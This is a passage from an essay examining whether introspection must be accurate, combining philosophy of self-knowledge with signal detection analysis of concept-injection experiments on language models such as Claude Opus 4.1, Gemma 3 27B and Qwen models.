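Ramm's account also suggests that introspection can improve. He cites experiments by Pearson and colleagues in which people judged the vividness of their mental images. The researchers checked these judgments by showing a different pattern to each eye and recording which one the person saw, and found that the judgments were fairly accurate. A later study found that training improved them. This evidence is more direct than the many studies that compare people's descriptions of their imagery with their performance on other tasks. By Peels's count, Schwitzgebel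 cites 21 such studies that found no relationship, 10 that found one and 13 with mixed results.

In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, Smithies accepts for the sake of argument that people's introspective judgments are unreliable, but still defends a kind of infallibility. He considers someone who is threatened with a red-hot poker and then touched with an ice cube, and who feels cold but believes that they feel heat. According to Smithies, the feeling of cold gives this person a reason to believe only that they feel cold, and they have failed to base their belief on it. He calls this a basing error. Perception also allows what he calls brute errors, in which a person has good evidence for a false belief, such as the evidence a convincing illusion provides.

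Smithies argues that brute errors cannot occur in introspection, because the evidence for having an experience is the experience itself. This makes the evidence infallible, but people can still be wrong in what they believe or say about their experiences. It also implies that one side of the dispute about thinking has better evidence just because it is right, even if neither side can tell which it is. Smithies replies that this is true only by ideal standards, and that by ordinary standards the best response may be to suspend judgment. His theory therefore cannot support a requirement that self-reports be accurate.

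### Were these mistakes introspective?

A mistake is introspective only if the person made it by introspecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the possibility that people have no introspective access to the causes of their behavior, and learn about them in some less trustworthy way. Errors about causes would then not be evidence of how well people know their current experiences or attitudes. Few philosophical theories have treated causes as the main subject of introspection.

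*Telling Just What We Know (2025)* objects to the stocking study, arguing that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection with reasoning and with looking back at the past. A shopper who knew nothing about the effect of position could still be right that she had hesitated between two pairs.

Nisbett and Wilson would accept much of this. They also thought that people's explanations came from general beliefs rather than introspection, and they wrote that people can know their attitudes and sensations with "near certainty". Their evidence therefore supports the view that introspection is limited in scope more than the view that it is inaccurate. It also shows that people cannot always tell whether they are introspecting, since the shoppers presumably thought they were reporting their reasons.

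Peels uses similar arguments for other kinds of error. In a 1942 survey, 29% of people said they dreamed in color. In a 1962 study, researchers woke people during the stage of sleep when most vivid dreams occur, and 83% of the dreams contained color. Schwitzgebel has argued that dreams probably did not change this much, so many of the reports were false. Peels replies that people who fill in a questionnaire long after a dream are relying on memory, not introspection.

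Peels also considers the human ability to locate objects by echo. In one experiment, blindfolded students listened for a nearby wall and, after the experimenters removed it, walked to where they thought it had been. They could tell the distances apart, although most people would deny having this ability. Peels argues that this denial is a general belief about oneself, not a report of an experience. At most, people fail to notice experiences of echoes, which counts against self-intimation but does not make any introspective report false.

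Schwitzgebel would count such failures as unreliability too. He compares introspection to a secretary, who can be unreliable by doing the work badly or by not doing it at all. An accuracy requirement that applied only to the reports people make would ignore the second problem, because someone who reported one intense pain correctly and noticed nothing else would fully meet it.

Research on implicit bias raises the question of classification again. Some people sincerely deny being prejudiced but are slower to pair Black faces with positive words than with negative ones in timed tests. These people may have failed to introspect an attitude, if that is what the tests reveal, or they may have described their attitudes correctly, if the tests reveal only an association between ideas.

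### Is either lesson circular?

People draw two conclusions from the errors of human introspection, and the argument for either can be circular. One is that introspection needs little accuracy, because humans introspect and often get it wrong. The other is that introspection is accurate by definition, and that people introspect fewer of their states than they think.

The second is circular if it excludes reports only because they are false. "Introspection is accurate" would then be true whatever anyone discovered. To avoid this, the reason for excluding false reports must also exclude true reports produced in the same way. Nisbett and Wilson meet this condition because they exclude even correct explanations if they come from general beliefs. Peels's time limit also meets it, since a questionnaire about last month's dreams relies on memory even when the answers are right.

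Such a reason is harder to find for peripheral vision. Schwitzgebel calls it arbitrary to count a report of seeing red as introspection but not a report about the clarity of the whole visual field, because people seem to produce both in the same way. One could answer that the report about clarity combines many glances, while the report of seeing red concerns a single moment. This distinction would not be circular, because it would exclude true generalizations along with false ones. But it would not exclude Schwitzgebel's denial that he was angry, which also concerned a single moment.

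Peels's reply to an experiment by Anthony Marcel shows how easily this kind of defense can excuse too much. Marcel asked people to report a slight increase in light by blinking, pressing a button or saying "yes". In later trials, they reported 78% of the increases by blinking but only 58% by speaking. They also wrongly reported an increase less often when they blinked, and the different responses often conflicted on the same trial. Peels points out that the changes in light were small and brief. He also suggests that the way people report could affect what they experience, so all their reports might be true. Without separate evidence that the experience changed, this second suggestion could excuse almost any contradiction.

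The first lesson has its own circularity problem. Schwitzgebel leaves open what introspection is, but asks readers to treat it as "the primary method by which we normally reach judgments about our experience" in his examples. Whatever method people use in those examples then counts as introspection, so their mistakes count as mistakes of introspection. Yet he suspects that people sometimes infer what they are experiencing from facts about the world. When he eats a burrito, he knows that it contains cheese and may simply infer that it tastes cheesy to him. Nisbett and Wilson would not call this introspection. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can fully separate such inferences from introspection, but if they can't be separated, it is unclear which of the two caused the mistakes. His warning that people should not trust their judgments about experience does not depend on the answer, but the claim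 that introspection needs little accuracy requires that introspection caused the mistakes.

To draw either lesson, we need a way to identify introspection without first checking whether the report is true, and grounding could provide one. Smithies notes that Schwitzgebel himself, in later work, expects an introspective judgment to show "some relatively direct sensitivity to the target state", or at least to aim at it. A shopper would probably have praised the quality of the stockings whatever had influenced her choice, so her explanation fails this test. The ice cube victim's report probably passes. They would presumably not have reported heat on their neck without a sensation there, so the report depended on the sensation even though it described it wrongly.

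If that is right, the victim was introspecting and made a mistake, and a definition that requires every introspective report to be true is too strict. A weaker requirement could still be correct, because the same person is usually right about feeling hot or cold. We cannot tell from human errors whether a process that was never right could be introspection, since even Schwitzgebel agrees that people get the easy cases right.

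## How is accuracy above chance measured?

Counting correct reports is not enough to show that a model's introspection is more accurate than guessing, because a model can be right on most trials by always giving the same answer. For example, if a state is present on 5% of trials, a model that always says "no" is correct on 95% of them, even though its answer never depends on the state.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

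Signal detection theory avoids this problem by scoring trials where the state is present separately from trials where it is absent. When the state is present, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. When it is absent, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of present trials that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent trials that do. For the model that always says "no", both rates are zero. Because they are equal, its answers carry no information about the state.

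Signal detection theory assumes that every trial produces an internal response of some strength. Random noise makes this strength vary, so the response is sometimes strong when the state is absent or weak when it is present. The reporter says "yes" whenever the response exceeds a level called the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average response with the state present and the average with it absent. Response bias depends on where the reporter sets the criterion. A lower criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms.

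The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that "yes" is equally likely whether or not the state is present, and a d′ of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart.

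Suppose two reporters each face 100 trials with the state present and 100 with it absent. Reporter A has 20 hits and no false alarms, so it is correct on 120 of 200 trials, or 60%. The formula cannot use a false-alarm rate of zero, because z(0) is minus infinity, so researchers often add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A's hit rate becomes 20.5/101 and its false-alarm rate 0.5/101, and d′ is −0.83 − (−2.58), or about 1.75.

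Reporter B says "yes" 40% of the time on both kinds of trial. It is correct on 50% of trials and its d′ is 0. B has twice as many hits as A but no access to the state.

A's score of 60% looks poor mainly because A rarely says "yes". A reporter with the same d′ and a criterion halfway between the two averages would be correct about 81% of the time.

A d′ calculated from zero false alarms should be interpreted with some caution because it depends on the number of trials. If A had 200 hits in 1,000 trials and no false alarms in another 1,000, its rates would be the same but its d′ would be about 2.45. The larger experiment would give better evidence that false alarms are rare, since zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence.

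### Pain, fear and the dentist

Morales makes the philosophical case for applying signal detection theory to self-knowledge in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*. He assumes that introspection is a "garden-variety" capacity, like perception or memory, which does well in some conditions and badly in others. Philosophers who think introspection is infallible, and those who think it is hopeless, avoid the question of when it works. In perception, a brighter or louder stimulus usually produces a stronger internal response, which makes the judgment more reliable. Morales proposes that a more intense experience likewise produces a stronger response in introspection and so a more reliable judgment.

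Two patients have taken painkillers for a toothache, and each still has mild pain. Their pain is equally mild and produces an equally strong internal response. The first patient attends to the tooth and sincerely but wrongly judges that the pain has gone. The second knows from experience that painkillers take hours to work fully, so is readier to classify a faint response as pain, and correctly reports that the tooth still hurts. The two have the same sensitivity and differ only in their criterion. The second patient will also report more pains that aren't there.

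A third patient is under a powerful anaesthetic and yelps before the dentist touches them. Morales suggests that fear and the vibration of the instruments may have strengthened the patient's internal response, or that fear may have lowered the criterion so far that almost any response counted as pain.

The two patients with mild pain are a problem for a rule that counts only true reports as introspective. It would count the second patient's report but not the first's, although both had the same access to their pain and differed only in how readily they said "yes". A requirement on sensitivity would treat the two patients alike.

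These cases are thought experiments, and Morales uses the theory's ideas more than its mathematics. Calculating d′ for toothache would require knowing, independently of the patient's report, whether each pain was present. Morales's model also covers only conscious experiences that vary in intensity. Experimenters can create a state in a language model, set its strength and leave it out on other trials, without settling whether the language model is conscious.

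### Lindsey's experiment step by step

Concept injection starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept. To make the vector for "bread", Lindsey asked the model "Tell me about bread" and recorded one layer's activations just before the model answered. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about 100 other words. This removes what the requests have in common and leaves mostly what is specific to bread. He made vectors this way for 50 randomly selected words, including "dust", "poetry" and "volcanoes".

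In a short conversation, the user then told the model that they were a researcher who could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. After the model replied "Ok", the user asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activations from just before this question until the end of the model's answer, at the layer he had taken it from. He multiplied the vector by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8. Control trials used the same words without a vector.

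Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer succeeded if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept or a closely related one. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", commented on the odd word and only then reported an injection, which it could have inferred from its own sentence.

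Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with injections at strength 2, about two thirds of the way through the network. Weaker injections usually went unreported, as expected under Morales's model. But a stronger state did not always make for a better report, because at high strengths the concept took over the language model's answers. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

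Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. Ten successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%, and picking the best of many combinations tends to overestimate the rate slightly. A second version of the question gave a similar result, with success in 18% of 50 trials. In that version, the user invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect an injection.

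The 20% counts only injections that the model both reported and named correctly, whereas any claim of an injected thought on a control trial counted as a false alarm. Opus 4.1's hit rate, the share of injection trials on which it said "yes", was therefore at least 20%, and it was at least as sensitive to the presence of an injection as Reporter A.

False alarms varied greatly between models. The other released Claude models, like Opus 4.1, made none. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, and some of these often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. The helpful-only versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus still succeeded significantly more often than they raised false alarms. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, generally had fairly high false-alarm rates, and none had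 a success rate above its false-alarm rate.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, it said yes on 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. The 42% rate is higher than the main test's success rate, but d′ is only about 0.6. Only two of the 50 answers on injection trials suggested any awareness of the concept.

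Lindsey ran these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the models tested are several generations behind the current ones. Most later work has used open models, whose activations anyone can alter.

### Results in open models

Lederman and Mahowald found higher detection rates than Lindsey, partly because they counted answers that named the wrong concept. Besides Llama 3.1 405B, which had a detection rate of 31.7%, they tested Qwen3 235B, which reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers at its best layer. Qwen raised no false alarms either, but it had only 30 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%.

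*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which mainly studies Google's Gemma 3 27B, describes a real case like Reporter B. The base model reported an injected thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. By hit rate alone, it would have ranked well above Claude Opus 4.1.

The researchers also tested the finished Gemma model, trained as an assistant. At a moderate injection strength, it detected 10.8% of injections and made no false alarms. They then removed the direction in its activations that leads it to refuse requests. After that, it detected 63.8% of injections, and its false-alarm rate rose to 7.3%. They conclude that the model's introspective ability is greater than its usual answers show.

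It is unclear whether sensitivity improved. The new rates give a d′ of about 1.8, but the old d′ depends on how many control trials the false-positive rate of zero was based on. With 100 control trials, the old d′ would be about 1.3, and removing refusals would have improved sensitivity. With 1,000, it would be about 2.1, and removing refusals would have made the model more likely to say "yes" but slightly worse at telling the two kinds of trial apart.

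Sensitivity clearly changed in an experiment by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), reported in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what it had stored from the earlier text. They measured the probability the model gave to "yes" instead of collecting answers. With a plain question, this was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, which is almost no difference. When they added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probabilities became 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. If the document had only encouraged the model to say "yes", both probabilities would have risen by similar amounts.

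The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. A model that cannot distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one scores 50%. Llama's score fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, so it had become more likely to say "yes" without an injection than with one.

The table gives d′ for these results. Where there were no false alarms, it uses the same correction as for Reporter A.

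| Source | Model and condition | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, base model | about 40% | 42.3% | about 0 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, "anything unusual?" | 42% | 20% | 0.6 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.8 |
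| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 | 1.9 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.2 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 | 2.2 |

Three of the models said "yes" to about 40% of injections, with d′ values of about 0, 0.6 and 2.2.

Models trained for the task do far better. Singh and colleagues cite a version of Qwen2.5-32B that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a model trained this way to check that its method can find the ability where it exists, and obtains a d′ of 5.15. Singh and colleagues point out that training may install a mechanism just for this task, so these scores show that a model can learn to report injections but not that it could do so before training.

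### When the injection itself makes "yes" likelier

A high d′ does not rule out every kind of bias. The formula corrects for a tendency to say "yes" that is the same on all trials. But suppose an injection disturbs the network in a way that makes "yes" a more likely answer to any question. The hit rate would rise but the false-alarm rate would not, because control trials contain no injection, so d′ would be high. The model's answers would depend causally on the injection, but they would not be reports of it, since the injection would also make the model more likely to say "yes" when asked whether penguins live at the North Pole.

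To test for this, experimenters inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no". Lindsey used 20 such questions, including "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" and "Are you a human?". Injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often.

A much smaller model failed this test. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought. They compared the model's scores for "YES" and "NO", after correcting for its usual preference for "NO". By this measure, the model was right 97.3% of the time at the best setting. But the injection raised "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 points on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on unrelated questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation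 of 0.999, so the apparent detection was entirely a general shift towards "YES".

Larger models fall in between. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign that injection made Qwen3 235B say "yes" to plain factual questions. They then asked questions closer to the original, such as whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" to this as often as it did to the question about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

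At the better layers, Qwen reported its own injections more often than any of these rates, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it detects them there. But the margin is smaller than the absence of false alarms suggests. If we use 29% as the false-alarm rate, a hit rate of 53.9% gives a d′ of about 0.65, not 2.2. The comparison is rough because the 53.9% is an average over several injection strengths and the 29% comes from one of them.

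Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Injection shifted the answers to easy factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it shifted the answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", by up to 25.8 points. The answers to the question about injection shifted by up to 39.1 points, but in several conditions they shifted less than the answers to the questions people often get wrong. Injection may therefore have its greatest effect on answers the model is unsure about, and testing only easy questions would not reveal this effect.

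*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a test that doesn't depend on choosing the right control questions. If a vector worked only by pushing the activations towards "yes", the reversed vector would push them towards "no", and the model could never detect both. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected. For each pair, they injected the difference between the two concept vectors, then the reverse of that difference. Gemma reported both injections in 23.3% of pairs. A push towards "yes" cannot explain these detections, though it may explain some of the others.

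### Asking where instead of whether

Experimenters can also avoid the problem by asking a question that can't be answered with "yes", as Rubin and colleagues did when they asked OLMo which sentence they had altered. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) explains that a general shift towards "yes" cannot help the model answer correctly here, because it favors no sentence over another. A preference for a particular sentence number, such as the first or last, averages out if the experimenters inject at every position in turn.

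Early versions of the test used five sentences, so a guess would be right 20% of the time. With an injection at its best layer, Gemma 3 27B chose the correct sentence 98% of the time, although this figure comes from only 50 predictions.

Hahami and colleagues gave a ten-sentence version to Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose yes-or-no answers had been uninformative. It identified the altered sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers. Information about the injection was therefore available to the model, even though its yes-or-no answers had not revealed it.

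This test may be easier than it looks. OLMo scored 89.6% on the nine-sentence version, for example, and Rubin and colleagues could identify the altered sentence in the same network 99.1% of the time with a simple probe. Even in an untrained OLMo with random parameters, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. When they shuffled the correct answers, it was right 11.3% of the time, which is about chance. A network of this design evidently passes on some trace of an injection without training, and a model that has learned to use the trace need not have any wider access to its own processing. The test also does not show whether the model detects an injection or just picks the sentence that seems odd.

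A forced choice also cannot show how often a model reports an injection when there was none, because a model that has to name a sentence cannot say that nothing happened. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* allows that answer. The researchers gave models ten labeled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model could answer with one of the ten labels or with "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so they did not need another model to judge it, and the model had no earlier words of its own to draw on.

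They report the two kinds of trial separately, averaged over six ways of labeling the words:

| Model | Correct position, with injection | Correct "none", without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |

On average, all three models located injections far more often than the 10% expected from guessing among the positions, but accuracy varied widely between labels. With digits in random order, Llama named the correct position on 36% of injection trials, but it also reported an injection on 87% of the trials without one, an error that the location score does not measure. The conditions were also favorable, because the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that each model located best in preliminary trials. With random vectors of the same size, the models scored below chance.

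### Confidence and meta-d′

The measures so far test how well a model reports a state that someone else has created. Psychologists also measure how well people judge whether their own answers are correct. Suppose two models each get 75% of a quiz right. The first reports being sure of 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, while the second reports being sure of 60% of both. Only the first model's reported confidence helps distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

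Meta-d′ puts this ability on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the reporter judged its answers using all the information behind them. The ratings use all of that information when meta-d′ equals d′, and they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when it is zero, as it would be for the second model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* calls meta-d′ the established estimator of this kind of sensitivity and applies methods from the same tradition to language models.

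A person can do a task well but be poor at judging their own performance on it. Morales describes a 2014 study by Fleming and colleagues in which patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did as well as other people on a visual task, but judged their own performance only half as efficiently.

In a meta-d′ experiment, the experimenter only needs to know which of the model's answers were correct and doesn't need access to its activations. This makes the measure practical for ordinary questions but a good score harder to interpret. A model may be less confident about a question because it detects uncertainty in its own processing, or because it recognizes the kind of question that most models get wrong.

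## Can access that is systematically wrong still be introspection?

Suppose a state is present on half the trials, and a reporter says "no" whenever it is present and "yes" whenever it is absent. Every answer is false, but anyone who knows about the reversal can tell from each answer whether the state was present. A reporter that always says "no" is right half the time, but nobody can tell from its answers whether the state was present.

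### Truth and information

Information theory measures how much a report reduces a listener's uncertainty. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with even odds, so here the listener starts with 1 bit. If the reporter is right on 75% of trials of each kind, a "yes" leaves a 75% chance that the state is present and a 25% chance that it is absent. The remaining uncertainty is

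−0.75 × log₂(0.75) − 0.25 × log₂(0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits,

so the answer supplied about 0.19 bits.

| Reporter | Correct answers | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 1 bit |
| Always gives the opposite answer | 0% | 1 bit |
| Right on 75% of each kind of trial | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| Wrong on 75% of each kind of trial | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| Always says "no" | 50% | 0 bits |

This measure ignores which answer goes with which state, so a reporter gets the same score as one that always gives the opposite answer. But d′ is positive for the reporter that is right 75% of the time and negative for the one that is wrong 75% of the time. A listener who doesn't know about a reversal will form a false belief every time, and can discover the reversal only by comparing reports with ground truth.

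Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used this kind of measure when they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B which of nine concepts they had injected. Perfect answers would carry log₂(9), or about 3.17 bits. With the most favorable prompt, the model's choices carried 1.66 bits when the researchers read them from a layer near the end of the network. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". With the same prompt, its yes-or-no answers about whether a concept had been injected were no better than chance, so it carried a lot of information about a state it could not reliably report.

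A reporter that always says the opposite of what its state is would also be grounded if that state causes its answers, since a different state would have produced a different answer. Whether it introspects depends on whether introspection has to produce true answers.

### Is "introspect" a success word?

Some verbs, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called achievement words, apply only when the person succeeds. Nobody can see that a door is open if it is shut, or remember locking it if they left it unlocked. If "introspect" is an achievement word, a person who isn't angry cannot introspect that they are angry. They can only try and fail, as someone can try to win a race and lose.

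Another argument is that people value introspection because it lets them know their own minds, and a false belief isn't knowledge. The always-opposite reporter supplies all the information there is about its state, but if it believes its own reports, it is wrong about that state every time, so only someone else can use the information.

Both arguments fit "introspecting that something is so" better than they fit introspection as a process. "She saw that the lines were unequal" implies that they were unequal, but vision also produces illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The error goes in the same direction every time and persists after people measure the lines, but they still count as seeing them.

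A hallucination is different because there is no line to see. A self-report that depends on a state but misdescribes it is like an illusion, while confabulation is more like a hallucination. But the comparison only supports tolerating some error. People who see the Müller-Lyer lines are still right about how many there are and where they are. If they were wrong about all of this too, it would be hard to say that they saw the lines.

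Many philosophers think that introspection detects mental states somewhat as perception detects objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, a stroke or clever neurosurgery could break the link between a state and the judgment about it. The philosopher Crispin Wright has compared this picture of the mind to looking into a kaleidoscope, where only one person can see the pattern but may still describe it incorrectly.

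Errors can occur without brain damage. In *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, Dołęga points out that in Morales's signal detection model, ordinary noise can make a person misclassify an experience, or even mistake noise for one. Such noise produces scattered errors, which can bring d′ close to zero but cannot make "yes" consistently more common when the state is absent than when it is present. A consistent reversal would need another cause, such as a crossed connection, and the detection view does not rule one out.

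### Self-blindness

Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational creature cannot be completely cut off from its own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the "self-blind" creature he thought impossible. It is rational, understands what beliefs are and can wonder whether it has a particular one, but it cannot introspect its beliefs. It has to learn about them the way others would, for example by watching its own behavior.

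Suppose this creature has good evidence that it is raining. It also notices that it has left its umbrella at home, which suggests that it doesn't believe it is raining. Its evidence then supports saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining." Shoemaker argued that a creature that says such things doesn't understand what belief is, though this one was described as understanding it. If it always avoids saying them, it behaves like someone with ordinary self-knowledge, and we have no reason to call it self-blind.

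A creature with reversed access to its beliefs would be in a worse position, because it would say "It's raining, but I don't believe it" every time it noticed rain. If Shoemaker is right, no rational creature could be wrong about its beliefs in this way.

But people can avoid such sentences without looking inward. The philosopher Alex Byrne suggests that people follow the rule "If P, believe that you believe that P." Someone who follows it looks at the weather, concludes that it is raining and infers that they believe so. They are right about their belief even if they are wrong about the weather, because they believe it is raining once they have concluded that it is. Many philosophers would not call this introspection, since it does not detect an existing state.

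Shoemaker's argument also covers only a few kinds of state, mainly beliefs, desires, intentions and pains. It does not apply to a language model that fails to notice a change in its activations, because missing one is not irrational. If a model never writes "It's raining, but I don't believe it", this may be because people seldom write such sentences.

### Are constantly reversed reports really false?

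A defender of the truth requirement can argue that we have misread the always-opposite reporter. If it says "yes" exactly when the state is absent, then "yes" is its word for "absent", and all its reports are true. Many Bulgarians, for example, nod to say "no" and shake their heads to say "yes". A visitor who recorded every nod as a "yes" would find all the answers false, and should conclude that he had misread the gesture.

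This works only if nothing else determines what the reporter's answers mean. Dołęga describes a pair of simulated neural networks built by Pasquali and colleagues. One decides whether a visual stimulus is present, and the other bets high or low on whether that decision was right. If an engineer swapped the two betting outputs and they had no further effect, we could just swap their labels. But if a high bet put more money at stake, the betting network would now risk the most on the decisions most likely to be wrong. Those bets would still be mistakes after we swapped the labels, because they would still lose money.

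A language model also uses the words in its self-reports to answer other questions. If it reversed only its answers about injections, its "yes" would still mean yes when a user asked whether water contains hydrogen. Its self-reports about injections would therefore be false, though informative.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* may have found a case of this in OLMo 3.1 32B, which it tests at several stages of training. After the model had learned from example answers, it reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. Developers then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and afterwards it reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. When the researchers gave the earlier version similar training but rewarded the worse answers, it reported an injection 21.8 points less often when there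 was one. The lower rates may not reflect reversed access, however, because the grader counted incoherent answers as "no". Injections can make a model incoherent, which would lower the hit rate without affecting the false-alarm rate.

### Illusionism

Illusionism about consciousness, which Frankish and Kammerer both defend, poses the hardest problem for a truth requirement. People usually think that tasting coffee or feeling pain has a special felt quality, which philosophers call phenomenal character. Illusionists say that nothing has this quality. In their view, introspection responds to real features of mental states but misrepresents them as phenomenal. If they are right, everyone makes this mistake whenever they introspect an experience, yet illusionists still call the process introspection.

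Kammerer and Frankish distinguish how an introspective system groups states from how it characterizes them. A system could tell every pain from every itch and still be wrong about what pains and itches are. The grouping carries information about which state is present, even if the characterization is wrong in the same way every time.

They also imagine people who cannot detect their emotions directly. An unconscious system monitors their behavior and makes them literally see red when angry and blue when sad. Anger is not red, but someone who takes a walk whenever they see red makes good use of accurate information about their mood.

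Many philosophers reject illusionism. Some argue that if it seems to a person that they are in pain, then they are in pain, so the pain cannot be an illusion. Others could reinterpret reports of experience so that "the way this feels" refers to whatever feature of the brain introspection responds to, which would make the reports true. An illusionist can reply that people mean more than this, for example that the feeling is private and impossible to describe in physical terms.

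The meaning of "introspection" doesn't depend on whether illusionism is true. Illusionists claim that introspection misrepresents experience, and their opponents generally treat this claim as false rather than contradictory. If "introspection" applied only to true descriptions, the claim would be a contradiction, and nobody would need an argument about pain to refute it. But illusionists assume that introspection groups experiences fairly well, so their view gives no reason to count a process as introspection if it also gets the grouping wrong.

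Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's activations, but told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights to favor the concept, and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. With the document explaining how models could access their earlier states, its balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% when they described the injection correctly. They scored "yes" after an injection as correct, although there was no fine-tuning to detect. The model's answers therefore distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one well, but described the difference wrongly. The wrong description came from the prompt, and the researchers infer that the model could not tell exactly what they had done to it.

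### Where a false "no" comes from

Kammerer and Frankish point out that people's self-reports can differ because they are in different states, because they introspect differently, or because their beliefs and language lead them to report the result differently. These causes are hard to separate in people, but in a language model, researchers can change one part of the network and see whether the report changes.

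*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how an injection can change Gemma 3 27B's answer from "no" to "yes". In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of components each respond weakly to particular kinds of disturbance. Together they reduce the activity of later components, called gates, that favor the answer "no". The gates are active without an injection, so the model says "no". If an injection reduces their activity enough, the model can say "yes".

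When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also had the model complete a sentence that began with a claim to have detected a thought. With the gates back to normal, it named the right concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before. The change therefore reduced detection much more than naming. Naming is weaker evidence of introspection, though, because injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread" even without introspection.

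The researchers then gave the gates the activity they would have during an injection, without injecting anything. The model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. These reports were false, but they came partly from the same components as the true ones.

It is unclear whether the gates belong to the model's access or to its reporting. Dołęga raises a similar question about Morales's model, which includes both an internal response and a decision about how to classify it. If the response alone counts as access, Gemma has access to an injection as soon as its early components react. But each early component reacts to a particular kind of disturbance, and the gates combine their signals into something closer to a judgment that an injection has occurred. Lindsey requires a model to recognize its state internally before reporting it, and the gates are a better candidate for that recognition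 than any early component.

The default "no" also makes Gemma systematically wrong about some concepts. In tests of 500 concepts, with 100 trials each, Gemma detected 55 at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. After an injection of "mirrors", it denied detecting a thought and then mentioned the limitations of self-perception. Gemma also said "no" when nothing was injected, so its answers didn't show whether any of these 63 concepts had been injected. The network still contained some information about the injections. For example, Gemma never reported "monuments", but the early components reduced the activity of its main gate, though not enough to change the answer.

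### Removing the denial

Refusal training also affects Gemma's answers. Weakening its learned refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% but also caused some false alarms. It did not remove the default "no", because the gates still worked in the altered model.

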